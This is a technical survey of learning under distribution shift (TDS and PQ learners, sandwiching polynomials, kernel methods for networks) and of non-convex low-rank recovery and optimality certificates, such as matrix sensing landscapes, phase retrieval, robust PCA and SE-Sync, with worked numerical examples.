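A halfspace is a linear classifier that outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Let f(x) be 1 if w·x ≥ 3 and 0 otherwise, where w is an unknown unit vector. Under a standard Gaussian, only 0.13% of inputs have label 1, so the training data contain little information about w. In high dimensions, halfspaces pointing in very different directions fit the data, and the disagreement region can be very large.

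Moments settle this case without finding w. For every input,

0 ≤ f(x) ≤ (w·x)⁴/81,

because the right side is at least 1 whenever w·x ≥ 3. Under a standard Gaussian, (w·x)⁴ averages 3 in every direction. If the test inputs have the same fourth moments, at most 3/81 = 3.7% of them have label 1, whatever Q looks like otherwise. A classifier that always answers 0 is therefore wrong on at most 3.7% of them. The average of (w·x)⁴ is a weighted sum of averages of four-coordinate products, so checking all of those covers every possible w.

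The polynomials 0 and (w·x)⁴/81 are a sandwiching pair for f. In general, such a pair satisfies p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x, and p_up(x) − p_down(x) is small on average under P. The general TDS algorithm rejects if the low-degree moments of the test inputs differ from those of P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predicts the sign of that polynomial.

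The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same under P and Q when their moments match. The fitted polynomial therefore stays close to the sandwiching pair on Q, and so to f, which lies between them. An ordinary approximation, accurate only on average under P, would not be enough, because Q might concentrate on the inputs where it is inaccurate.

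For inputs with d coordinates, the running time grows like d raised to a multiple of k. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, Klivans and colleagues combine moments with the disagreement region to get a running time whose exponent is proportional to only log(1/ε). But certifying the result can be much harder than learning. For convex sets under a Gaussian, ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √d, while any TDS learner with ε at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test samples when d is large.

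Better sandwiching pairs directly improve these methods. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) reduced the required degree for arbitrary combinations of k halfspaces under a Gaussian from exponential in k to about k⁵.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners, which need the squared gap between the two polynomials to be small on average. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small average unsquared gap is enough. Matching moments exactly can't work for PQ learning. For example, if P is uniform from −1 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0 to 1, a learner that keeps most of P must keep most of Q, and the two still have different moments.

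Their algorithm instead searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average is far larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, running the search separately on inputs where h outputs 1 and inputs where it outputs 0. It abstains where that polynomial is large, which removes many test inputs but few training inputs, and then repeats the search.

Small amounts of label noise can still weaken the guarantee considerably. The bound on the test error includes a term that adds the training error of f* to the lowest training error in F and divides the sum by the permitted abstention rate. If each of these errors is 1% and the learner may abstain on 10% of inputs from P, this term alone is 20%.

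### Neural networks that predict numbers

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks that predict a number instead of a label. Loss here is root-mean-square error. If the learner accepts, its test loss is at most the lowest training loss of any network in the class, plus λ (now a sum of losses), plus ε.

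Fitting a network's weights is a non-convex problem. Their algorithm replaces the network with a weighted sum of kernel functions K(x, z), each of which measures the similarity between x and a reference input z. Such sums can approximate every network in the class, and finding the best weights is a convex problem. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw reference inputs from both P and Q, with labels only for those from P.
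2. Fit the weights to the labelled reference examples by least squares, with a limit on the size of the resulting function.
3. Describe every input x by its similarity to each reference input from both samples. These similarities are the features of x.
4. Draw fresh inputs from both distributions. For each distribution, compute the average product of every pair of features. Call these covariance matrices Φ for P and Φ′ for Q.
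5. Find the largest ratio of aᵀΦ′a to aᵀΦa over all weight vectors a. Reject if it exceeds 1 by more than a small tolerance.
6. Otherwise, accept and output the fitted function, cut off at the largest and smallest possible labels.

The algorithm also rejects if any test input lies outside the ball that contains the training inputs.

Let â be the fitted weights, and let a* be weights that approximate f*, the network with the smallest joint loss. Using reference inputs from both samples ensures that some a* approximates f* well on both. The mean squared difference between the two functions is (â − a*)ᵀΦ(â − a*) on P, and the same expression with Φ′ on Q. Both functions fit the training labels about as well as the class allows, which limits their difference on P. Computing a* requires test labels, but step 5 covers every possible value of â − a*. A routine eigenvalue calculation gives the largest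 ratio.

The matrices must be compared by ratio because a small difference between them can have a large effect. Suppose one feature has a mean square of 0.01 on P and 0.04 on Q, a difference of only 0.03. If two functions differ by 5 times that feature, their mean squared difference is 0.25 on P and 1 on Q, so it grows by the same factor of 4 as the feature's mean square.

The fast version of this method assumes that the training inputs lie in a known ball and are hypercontractive, which roughly means that rare inputs can't dominate the average size of a polynomial. Without hypercontractivity, two samples from the same distribution might fail the test. The other version compares moments directly instead of using kernel features, and it allows unbounded training inputs if their tails are strictly thinner than exponential in every direction, as a Gaussian's are.

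Both versions allow any test inputs but assume that the training and test labels lie between −M and M. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that a weaker limit on extreme labels is enough, but that some limit is necessary.

In the table of running times, d is the number of inputs, k the number of units in the first hidden layer and t the number of layers of weights. Poly means a polynomial in the listed quantities, O hides constant factors and Õ also hides logarithmic ones. The running times in the middle column are for inputs in a ball of radius 1, and those in the last column are for inputs with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. In both columns, the size of the network's weights is treated as constant.

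| Network | Bounded training inputs | Gaussian-like tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, one hidden layer | poly(d, M, 1/ε) | d^poly(k·log(M/ε)) |
| Single ReLU | poly(d, M) · 2^O(1/ε) | d^poly(k·log M/ε) |
| Sigmoid, t layers | poly(d, M) · 2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) | d^poly(k·log M·(log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Slope-1 units such as ReLU, t layers | poly(d, M) · 2^Õ(k^1.5·2^(t−1)/ε) | d^poly(k·2^(t−1)·log M/ε) |

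Only the first entry is polynomial in everything listed. Sigmoids do better than ReLUs because low-degree polynomials approximate smooth curves well but sharp bends poorly.

### Rejecting a set is as hard as rejecting points

A PQ learner can easily be converted into a TDS learner by rejecting the test set when the PQ learner abstains on too many inputs. Converting a TDS learner into a PQ learner looks harder, because a TDS learner that rejects a test set doesn't identify the inputs responsible. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) that this is also possible, provided that the TDS learner works for every training distribution.

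If the TDS learner accepts, we can use its classifier on every input. If it often rejects, its decision distinguishes m test inputs from m training inputs, since it would nearly always accept the latter. If we replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate must drop by at least order 1/m at one of the replacements, so the learner's decision there gives a correspondingly small amount of information about whether a single input came from P or Q.

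Boosting combines many weak rules like this into a strong one. The algorithm sends inputs down a branching sequence of weak rules and runs the TDS learner again on the inputs that reach each branch. This divides the inputs into three kinds of region:

- Where the TDS learner accepts, use the classifier it returns for that region.
- Where nearly all the inputs come from Q, abstain.
- Where nearly all the inputs come from P, give any answer, because few test inputs fall there.

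In the threshold example where 30% of test inputs fall in the gap, the gap is of the second kind. The conversion increases the running time only polynomially, and the error and abstention rates remain proportional to ε.

The equivalence also transfers hardness results from PQ learning to TDS learning. Without assumptions on P, TDS learning of halfspaces to accuracy ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. When the proof appeared, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for learning the intersection of even two halfspaces. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning intersections of many halfspaces takes more than polynomial time. Efficient TDS learning of halfspaces therefore seems to need assumptions like the Gaussian ones above.

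The same paper shows that label queries avoid this obstacle. Before seeing the test set, the learner may query the labels of any inputs it chooses. For a halfspace through the origin with direction w, it queries random Gaussian points, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. The resulting vector points approximately along w.

If the resulting estimate ŵ is within γ/3 of w, then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 for any input x of length 1. When ŵ·x is at least 2γ/3 from zero, it has the same sign as w·x, so the prediction is correct. The learner abstains on inputs closer to the boundary. To classify more of them, it transforms the remaining training inputs so that a reasonable share lies farther from the boundary, and repeats the procedure until at most a fraction ε remains. Klivans and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for every P and Q.

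In practice, someone has to answer the queries, and a doctor can't say whether a random point in the space of images shows a tumor, because such a point looks like static.

### Shift multiaccuracy

The usual guarantee for TDS learning with noisy labels is an error of at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in F. If there is no shift and the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, then λ is 10% and the bound is 15% plus ε, whereas ordinary learning theory guarantees 5% plus ε.

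In November 2026, Stavropoulos removed the separate opt term by training for a different goal. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

SMAE(h) = max over f in F of [Pr_Q(h ≠ f) − err_P(f)].

This quantity involves only training labels and test inputs. If it is at most ε, h disagrees with f* on Q with probability at most err_P(f*) + ε. Adding f*'s test error gives err_Q(h) ≤ λ + ε. In the example, the bound falls from 15% to 10% + ε.

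For example, suppose all inputs look alike, 70% of the training labels are 1, and F contains only "always 0" and "always 1". "Always 1" has the lowest training error, so opt is 30%. If every test label is 0, then "always 0" gives λ = 70%, and "always 1" has a test error of 100%, which equals opt + λ. A classifier that predicts 1 with probability 70% has SMAE = 0 and a test error of 70%, which equals λ.

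The new method improves the worst-case guarantee, but hedging increases the error when the labels don't change. The random classifier is then wrong 42% of the time, compared with 30% for "always 1".

To make SMAE small, the learner first satisfies the corresponding condition on P, called multiaccuracy, and then checks that the discrepancy between P and Q is small. Known methods based on sandwiching polynomials can do both in about the same time as before. The new definition also makes TDS learning at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels. For halfspaces under a Gaussian, this raises the known lower bound on the running time of a broad class of algorithms, including gradient descent, from roughly d^(log 1/ε) to d^(1/ε), up to constants in the exponent. The best known upper bound is about d^(1/ε²). The guarantee still includes the joint error λ, which the learner cannot observe.

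### The distance to networks in use

The efficient results cover halfspaces, small logical formulas and shallow networks, and even these have large theoretical requirements. For the kernel method with ε = 0.1, setting every other constant and logarithm in the formulas to 1 gives 10,000 reference inputs from each distribution and 10¹² fresh ones. These figures come from a proof, and far fewer samples may suffice in practice. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 100 units in the first, the exponent in the table is about 40,000 before constants. Checking the moments of 784-pixel images up to degree 4 requires comparing about 16 billion averages.

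Rejectron has no such restriction on the class, but its guarantee weakens as the class grows. α,β-CROWN could verify classifiers with 138 million parameters on some tasks. If an image classifier of that size has a VC dimension about equal to its number of parameters, Rejectron's guarantee would require roughly three trillion labelled training examples, and as many test inputs, to limit abstention to 10% and error to 20% on future inputs.

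Large networks cause a further problem because many of them can fit almost any labelling of their training inputs. If Rejectron searched a class of such networks, it could nearly always find one that agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on the test data, so it would abstain on almost everything. Searching a narrower class would reduce the abstentions, but that class might contain no classifier that fits both distributions, and λ could then be large.

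## When local search solves a non-convex inverse problem

The kernel method for TDS learning avoids non-convex training by fitting a different, convex model. For some problems this is unnecessary, because one can prove that ordinary local search on the non-convex objective finds the right answer. The best-understood cases are inverse problems whose unknown is a low-rank matrix, or can be rewritten as one:

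- Matrix sensing recovers a matrix from weighted sums of its entries. Physicists use it to reconstruct quantum states.
- Matrix completion fills in missing entries, such as the ratings that users of a film service would give to films they haven't seen.
- Phase retrieval recovers a signal from the strengths of waves without their phases. X-ray crystallography depends on it, because detectors record only how strong the diffracted waves are.
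- Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) separates a low-rank matrix from large errors in a few entries. If each frame of a video from a fixed camera is one column, the still background is the low-rank part and people walking past are the errors.

### Two thin factors instead of one large matrix

In matrix sensing, the unknown M* has d₁ rows, d₂ columns and rank r*. Each measurement is b_i = ⟨A_i, M*⟩ + ξ_i, where ⟨A, M⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ξ_i is noise. Let 𝒜(M) be the list of all n noiseless measurements of M. The standard convex method minimizes

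½‖𝒜(M) − b‖² + λ‖M‖_nuc.

The nuclear norm ‖M‖_nuc is the sum of the singular values of M, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in the matrix. Penalizing this norm favors low-rank matrices.

A matrix with 10,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 80 million entries, and the convex method has to handle all of them. The alternative is to write M = UVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each. This takes only r(d₁ + d₂) numbers, or 3.6 million for r = 200. The user chooses the search rank r. Since the true rank is usually unknown, r is often larger than r*, which makes the problem overparametrized. The factored problem minimizes

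½‖𝒜(UVᵀ) − b‖² + (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²).

The penalty is equivalent to the one above, because its smallest value over all factorizations of M is λ‖M‖_nuc.

The product makes the problem non-convex even for a 1 × 1 matrix. The loss ½(uv − 1)² is 0 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but ½ at the point halfway between them, (0, 0). The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. But the loss curves downward along the line u = v, so a small random push is enough for it to escape.

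At a second-order critical point, the gradient is zero and the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction. The point (0, 0) is not one, but every local minimum is, and so are some flat points, such as the shelf S on the earlier curve. Standard local search methods can guarantee convergence to a second-order critical point but, in general, nothing better. If every such point is a good answer, the starting point doesn't matter, and the landscape is called benign.

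### The isometry threshold

Proofs of a benign landscape need an assumption about the measurements. The usual one is the restricted isometry property (RIP). The measurements have this property at rank k, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖²

for every matrix E of rank at most k, where ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With a small δ, two clearly different low-rank matrices can't produce nearly the same data. If the A_i have independent Gaussian entries, a number of measurements proportional to k(d₁ + d₂)/δ² is enough, with high probability and after rescaling.

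McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, found exactly how much isometry is needed. If the constant δ at rank r + r* satisfies

δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/r)),

then every second-order critical point is close to M*, and without noise or penalty it equals M*. The limit is 1/2 if the search rank equals the true rank, 2/3 if it is four times as large and 3/4 if it is nine times as large.

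The condition on δ cannot be weakened, because McRae and Zhang construct a counterexample for every search rank at which δ reaches the limit. In *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (2018), Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues had already found a rank-1 problem with δ = 1/2 in which stochastic gradient descent from random starting points failed 12% of the time.

To state the error under noise, let N be the largest singular value of the matrix Σξ_iA_i. Then

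‖UVᵀ − M*‖ ≤ [6√r*·λ + √(r + r*)·max(N − λ, 0)] / [1/(1 + √(r*/r)) − δ].

Without a penalty, the numerator grows with the search rank, because the extra columns can fit noise. With λ = N, the second term disappears and the numerator no longer depends on r. The first term comes from the penalty, which shrinks the singular values of the answer. With the constants in this theorem, λ = N gives a smaller bound than λ = 0 only if r is more than 35 times r*. McRae and Zhang show that the two terms have the right size up to a constant factor.

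The convex method tolerates worse measurements, with a limit of 1/√2 (about 0.71) at rank 2r*, compared with 1/2 for factored search at the true rank. But when the measurements are good, the factored method can be more accurate. *A High-Dimensional Statistical Theory for Convex and Nonconvex Matrix Sensing* (Agterberg and Vidal, 2025) shows that in large problems with Gaussian measurements and noise and a known rank, every local minimum of the factored problem without a penalty has a lower mean squared error than the convex solution. The convex method subtracts about the same amount from every singular value, including those that carry the signal, while the factored method leaves the r largest unchanged.

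### How a larger search rank can create a bad minimum

A common way to close the gap with the convex method is to increase the search rank, since this raises the limit on δ. If r = 6r*, for example, the limit is 0.710, slightly above 1/√2. But the theorem then requires isometry at rank 7r* instead of 2r*, and δ cannot decrease as the condition covers more matrices. McRae and Zhang built an example in which δ grows too fast for the higher limit to help.

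The condition number κ is the largest value of ‖𝒜(E)‖² divided by the smallest, over all E with ‖E‖ = 1 and rank at most r + r*. In terms of κ, the theorem requires κ < 1 + 2√(r/r*).

Take 100 × 100 matrices, and let M* have a 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else, so that r* = 1. Let G be the diagonal matrix whose first five diagonal entries are

1/√2, −1/√8, −1/√8, −1/√8, −1/√8,

with zeros elsewhere. Its squared entries add up to 1/2 + 4/8 = 1. Choose noiseless measurements for which

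‖𝒜(E)‖² = ‖E‖² − (5/6)⟨G, E⟩².

They preserve the length of every matrix at right angles to G, but for E = G the squared length falls to 1/6. The condition number over all matrices is therefore 6. But G has rank 5, and a matrix of lower rank can align with it only partly, so κ is smaller at low ranks:

| Search rank | κ | Limit | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3.00 | benign |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 | benign |
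| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 | benign |
| 4 | 6.00 | 5.00 | bad local minimum |
| 5 | 6.00 | 5.47 | no guarantee |
| 6 | 6.00 | 5.90 | no guarantee |
| 7 | 6.00 | 6.29 | benign |

At search rank 4, the bad minimum is the diagonal matrix with 0 in the top left corner, 5/14 in the next four diagonal entries and 0 in the rest. Its loss is 1/7, and its distance from M* is 1.23, so it is a worse answer than the zero matrix, whose distance is 1.

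Raising the top left entry by a small amount t would by itself lower the loss by 2t/7. But all four columns of the factors are already in use, so raising that entry requires tilting one of them. The tilt also creates off-diagonal entries and adds 5t/14 to the loss, for a net increase of t/14. McRae and Zhang show that no other small change lowers the loss either. With a fifth, empty column, the top left entry could rise on its own, so this point would no longer be a minimum.

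Practitioners often set the search rank above even a good estimate of the true rank because they believe extra parameters make the landscape easier to search. This is true if κ stays constant as the rank grows, as it does here from rank 4 upward. But from rank 1 to rank 4, κ grows faster than the limit, and the extra columns add a bad local minimum to a problem that local search could solve. Good isometry at rank 2r* doesn't prevent this, because however small δ is at that rank, McRae and Zhang can construct a problem with a bad local minimum at some larger search rank.

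The effect also occurs with random measurements. McRae and Zhang ran local search on 50 × 51 matrices of rank 2 with 475 Gaussian measurements, averaging over 50 random draws. The search succeeded when its own rank was set to 2, got stuck in bad minima at slightly larger ranks, and succeeded again as the rank grew further. McRae and Zhang leave the explanation to future work.

A large enough search rank r always helps. If r is at least the smaller dimension of the matrix, the factored problem has no bad second-order critical points, but it then saves no memory. McRae and Zhang cite a theorem that every second-order critical point is globally optimal once r exceeds about √(2n), where n is the number of measurements, if one first adds a random linear term to the objective. With the experiment's 475 measurements, r would have to be at least 31 to recover a matrix of rank 2.

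Some algorithms can avoid bad minima by starting from very small random factors and stopping after a carefully chosen number of steps. Their guarantees require isometry only at ranks near r*, even when r is much larger, but the constant δ must be far smaller than 1/2.

Extra columns also affect how far noise moves the answer. *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (Shi and Ma, 2026) bounds the distance between a noisy solution and the corresponding noiseless one. Sensitivity to noise generally increases with the search rank, but two solutions of the same rank can differ a lot because the loss may curve steeply around one and only slightly around the other, and noise moves the second farther. Shi and Ma's algorithm steers the search toward less sensitive solutions. For measurements that treat all directions alike, it reduced sensitivity by 18–29% without making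 the reconstruction less accurate.

### Phase retrieval, where extra columns help

Phase retrieval aims to recover a vector x* from measurements y_i = |⟨f_i, x*⟩|, where the vectors f_i are known. Squaring the measurements turns the problem into matrix sensing with an unknown rank-1 matrix x*x*ᵀ, because |⟨f_i, x*⟩|² = ⟨f_if_iᵀ, x*x*ᵀ⟩ for real vectors. One can then search over matrices XXᵀ, where X has p columns instead of one.

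For a single measurement, the loss is (|⟨f, x⟩| − y)². If ⟨f, x⟩ has the wrong sign, a search with one column can correct it only by passing through 0, where the loss is y². With two columns, fᵀX is a two-dimensional vector whose length should equal y. This vector can rotate to the opposite side of the origin without changing its length, so the loss stays the same.

McRae (2026) proves this advantage in *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, first posted in November 2025. For real signals, every second-order critical point satisfies the same error inequality as a global optimum, except for an added term proportional to 1/(p − 1), where p is the number of columns. Adding columns therefore shrinks the part of the error bound that comes from non-convexity. For a general class of random measurement vectors, a fixed number of columns is enough for a statistically optimal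 estimate at any signal length d, and the number of measurements only has to be proportional to d. An earlier result for the squared measurements needed a number of columns proportional to log d.

RIP doesn't hold in this setting, but positivity takes its place. Both x*x*ᵀ and the measurement matrices f_if_iᵀ are positive semidefinite, so the parts of a candidate XXᵀ outside the direction of x* add non-negative amounts to every measurement and can't cancel each other. In the counterexample above, G has both positive and negative entries, which lets errors cancel in the data.

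*Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) extended the guarantee to a more realistic model of imaging, in which light from the object passes through a random mask and a detector records the diffraction pattern. For a signal with n values, a number of masks proportional to log n is enough, and the noiseless landscape is then benign if the number of columns is at least a constant times log⁵(2n). For an image with a million pixels, log⁵(2n) is already about 640,000 before the constant, although it grows slowly with n. A million columns would make the factored problem at least as large as the convex one, so at this size the theorem doesn't yet justify a search that takes little computation.

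Noise limits accuracy even if the search succeeds. Huang, Li and Needell (2025), in *Stable Phase Retrieval*, consider detectors that count photons. If the object is bright enough, the best least-squares fit to m measurements has an error of order √(n/m), so halving the error takes four times as many measurements. This bound applies to the global minimum and doesn't show that local search finds it.

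### Robust PCA, where the truth may not be the minimum

Robust PCA starts from a fully observed matrix M = L + S, where L has low rank and S is zero except in a few entries. The factored method minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of XYᵀ − M. Absolute values are less sensitive than squares to a few huge errors, but they make the objective non-smooth.

Gong, Lai and Ma (2026), in *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA*, compared five methods on matrices with 10,000 rows and 8,000 columns. The true rank was 200 and the search rank 400. The error is relative to the size of L:

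| Method | Time (seconds) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Factored absolute loss, subgradient method | 199.4 | 0.0000000008 |
| Convex method (principal component pursuit) | 479.1 | 0.000000015 |
| Accelerated alternating projection | 196.0 | 0.00027 |
| Gradient descent for robust PCA | 254.1 | 0.078 |
| Non-convex alternating minimization | 321.0 | 0.46 |

The factored method was more accurate than the convex one and took less than half the time. No public code was available for the last two methods, so Gong and colleagues wrote their own versions, and the poor results may partly reflect the implementation.

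Their theorem, from January 2026, assumes that the errors fall in random places, that they affect a small enough share of the entries, and that no row or column dominates the patterns in L (incoherence). With high probability, every factorization of L is then a local minimum if the search rank equals the true rank. If the search rank is larger, the factorizations of L whose factors have only the true rank are saddle points, because the extra columns can start to fit the errors. In the experiment, the subgradient method came extremely close to L even though the search rank was twice the true rank. Gong and colleagues do not explain why a method would converge to a saddle point.

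Even if the true matrix L is a local minimum of the loss, it may not be the global minimum. Suppose every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix L is 1, and an error adds 10 to the top left entry. The observed rows are then (11, 1) and (1, 1), and the loss at L is 10. But the matrix with rows (11, 1) and (1, 1/11) also has rank 1, and its loss is only 10/11. Gong and colleagues prove that such errors exist for every nonzero L and every choice of corrupted entries. A reconstruction with a lower loss is therefore not necessarily better, and even one proven to be globally optimal may be wrong.

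### When the measurements violate the assumptions

Matrix completion fails the restricted isometry property (RIP) because a matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank 1, but all its measurements are zero if that entry is missing from the data. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (2019) notes that a similar condition holds only for matrices that are both low-rank and dense enough.

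*Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2016) proves that matrix completion has a benign landscape if each entry is observed independently with the same probability, the matrix is incoherent, and the objective includes a term that keeps the factors incoherent. Real film ratings don't meet the sampling condition, because some people rate far more films than others.

Extra observations can create bad local minima in matrix completion. *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary* (Cheng and Ge, 2018) gives examples in which this happens even though each entry is observed with at least the required probability, and sometimes a higher one. Reweighting the observed entries to resemble a uniform sample fixes the problem, and takes little more time than reading the data.

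When the observed entries are not sampled at random, matrix completion can have exponentially many bad solutions. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs completion problems for n × n matrices of rank 1 that have 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 bad solutions, which is 524,286 for n = 20. Another of its examples has bad solutions even though only two of the n² entries are missing.

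RIP also fails for measurements of the form A_i = a_ib_iᵀ, which take far less storage than full matrices. Suppose there are 1,000 measurements and the vectors are Gaussian with 100 entries each. For a typical matrix E with ‖E‖ = 1, ‖𝒜(E)‖² is about 1,000. But if E is one of the A_i rescaled to norm 1, that measurement alone contributes about 100 × 100 = 10,000, which makes the total about 11 times the typical value. Bringing this ratio close to 1 would require far more measurements than the matrix has entries.

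McRae solved this problem in *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (September 2026) by weakening the assumption. The upper bound on ‖𝒜(E)‖² only has to hold on the tangent space of M*, which contains the directions in which M* can start to move without changing its rank. A random a_ib_iᵀ is unlikely to point in one of these directions. The lower bound has to hold for differences between M* and other matrices of rank at most r. If the ratio of the upper constant to the lower one is below about 1.42, every second-order critical point is close to M*. The number of random rank-1 measurements needed is proportional to r(d₁ + d₂)log(d₁ + d₂), which is close to the minimum possible when r is near r*. The theorem still doesn't cover matrix completion, because the lower bound can fail when a candidate matrix isn't incoherent.

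### Why isometry is hard to check

All these theorems are a priori guarantees, so a user with a particular set of measurements has to check whether they apply. Computing the isometry constant δ is itself a non-convex problem, because it requires finding the largest and smallest values of ‖𝒜(E)‖² over all low-rank matrices E of unit length. Testing many matrices gives only a lower bound on δ, just as attacks give only a lower bound on a network's worst-case loss. In the 100 × 100 counterexample, ‖𝒜(E)‖² averages 0.9999 for random E, and a thousand random trials would almost certainly all be within 1% of perfect isometry, even though the condition number is 6.

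A valid upper bound on δ is easy to compute by dropping the rank condition and finding the extreme eigenvalues of 𝒜ᵀ𝒜. But when there are fewer measurements than matrix entries, which is the case where low-rank recovery is mostly of interest, some nonzero matrix has all-zero measurements, so the bound is at least 1 and useless.

The hardness proofs concern an older version of RIP, which applies to vectors with at most k nonzero entries instead of matrices of rank at most k. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) and *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) prove that testing whether a given measurement matrix has this property is NP-hard. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) proves that approximate testing is NP-hard too. For any δ, one can relax both k and δ by some constant factors and, unless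 P = NP, still no efficient algorithm can separate matrices that have the original property from those that lack even the relaxed version.

These are worst-case results, but Weed also cites evidence that the test is hard on average for a natural random model. Someone who designs an instrument with random measurements can rely on the theorem that such measurements have RIP with high probability. If the data come from an existing instrument, the user usually can't verify RIP and has to check the computed answer instead.

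## Proving after the fact that a computed solution is optimal

One way to check a computed answer is to use weak duality. The check works for problems with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints, and many other problems take this form once we add some variables. As Dümbgen, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Globally Optimal State Estimation Using Automatically Tightened Semidefinite Relaxations*, describe it, the procedure amounts to three steps:

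1. Solve the non-convex problem with a fast local method, which returns a candidate x̂.
2. Give each constraint a multiplier and combine the objective and constraints into one symmetric matrix S. Choose the multipliers so that Sx̂ = 0.
3. Compute the smallest eigenvalue of S. If it isn't negative, x̂ is a global optimum.

### Three signs

Suppose we want to recover three signs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1, from noisy scores for how strongly each pair seems to agree. The scores are 2 for the first and second signs, 2 for the first and third, and −0.5 for the second and third. We maximize the total agreement

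2x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ − 0.5x₂x₃.

Local search returns the answer in which all three signs are equal, with a total of 3.5. The constraints are x₁² = x₂² = x₃² = 1. The matrix S has their multipliers on the diagonal and the negated scores everywhere else:

```
 λ₁   −2    −2
 −2    λ₂    0.5
 −2    0.5   λ₃
```

For S to send (1, 1, 1) to zero, each row must add up to zero, so the multipliers are 4, 1.5 and 1.5. The eigenvalues are then 0, 1 and 6. None is negative, so the answer is optimal. The eigenvectors turn this into an identity that holds for every choice of signs:

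3.5 − agreement = (x₂ − x₃)²/4 + (2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)²/2.

The right side is never negative, so no choice of signs can beat 3.5. We could have tried every combination of three signs, but 1,000 signs have more than 10³⁰⁰ combinations. Computing the eigenvalues of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, however, is routine.

If the last score changes from −0.5 to −1.5, the all-equal answer is still optimal, with a total of 2.5 against 1.5 for the next best. But the row sums now allow only the multipliers 4, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second step. These give eigenvalues of −1, 0 and 6, and because one is negative, no certificate exists. The check is therefore sound but not complete. It can certify the all-equal answer only while the last score is at least −1, although that answer remains optimal down to −2.

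It fails because the multipliers prove a bound for a relaxed problem, which replaces the signs with unit vectors and the products of signs with dot products. With a score of −1.5, the best arrangement puts the second and third vectors 48 degrees to either side of the first, for a total of 2.83. No multipliers can prove a bound below that total, but the best ones reach it, so the all-equal answer is at most 1/3 below the optimum.

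A redundant constraint can close such a gap. Every choice of signs satisfies

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ ≤ 1,

but for the three vectors above, the left side is 1.44. Adding this constraint to the relaxation rules them out. The objective equals 1.5 times the left side plus 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.5x₁x₃, so it is at most 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, which certifies the answer.

Finding useful redundant constraints by hand can take a long time. Dümbgen and colleagues automate the search by generating random feasible points for a small version of the problem and looking for equations that all the points satisfy. They then turn these equations into templates for larger versions of the problem. The relaxations that need such constraints are generally still too slow to solve in real time.

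### Locating a robot

A robot that maps a building measures its own motion from one position to the next and sometimes recognizes a place it has already visited. Each measurement gives an approximate rotation and displacement between two poses (a pose is a position and an orientation). The robot's software then looks for the poses that best fit all the measurements. This problem is non-convex because the average of two rotation matrices is usually not a rotation.

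*SE-Sync* (Rosen, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that solves this problem and certifies the result. A formula gives the best positions for any fixed rotations, so only the rotations are left to find. The remaining problem looks like the one with three signs, except that each unknown is a 3 × 3 rotation matrix.

The relaxed problem for 10,000 poses involves a matrix with 30,000 rows, but general-purpose solvers can handle only a few thousand. SE-Sync therefore searches locally over a factored version, much like the low-rank methods for matrix sensing. It starts by giving each pose a 5 × 3 matrix, which has two more rows than a rotation needs. If the search ends at a second-order critical point whose rows are linearly dependent, that point is provably a global solution of the relaxed problem. Otherwise, SE-Sync adds another row and continues. One or two rounds are typically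 enough. Finally, it converts the result into proper rotations and compares their loss with the relaxation's lower bound. If the two are equal, the poses are optimal.

Rosen and colleagues also prove an a priori guarantee that, for each set of true poses and measured pairs, the relaxation is exact below some positive noise level. They give no formula for this level, because the estimates they could derive were far more pessimistic than their experiments. In simulations with about 1,000 poses, the relaxation stayed exact up to a typical rotation error of about 15 degrees, roughly ten times the error of the usual sensors. Users don't need to know this level, because they can check whether their own solution is certified by comparing its objective value with the lower bound.

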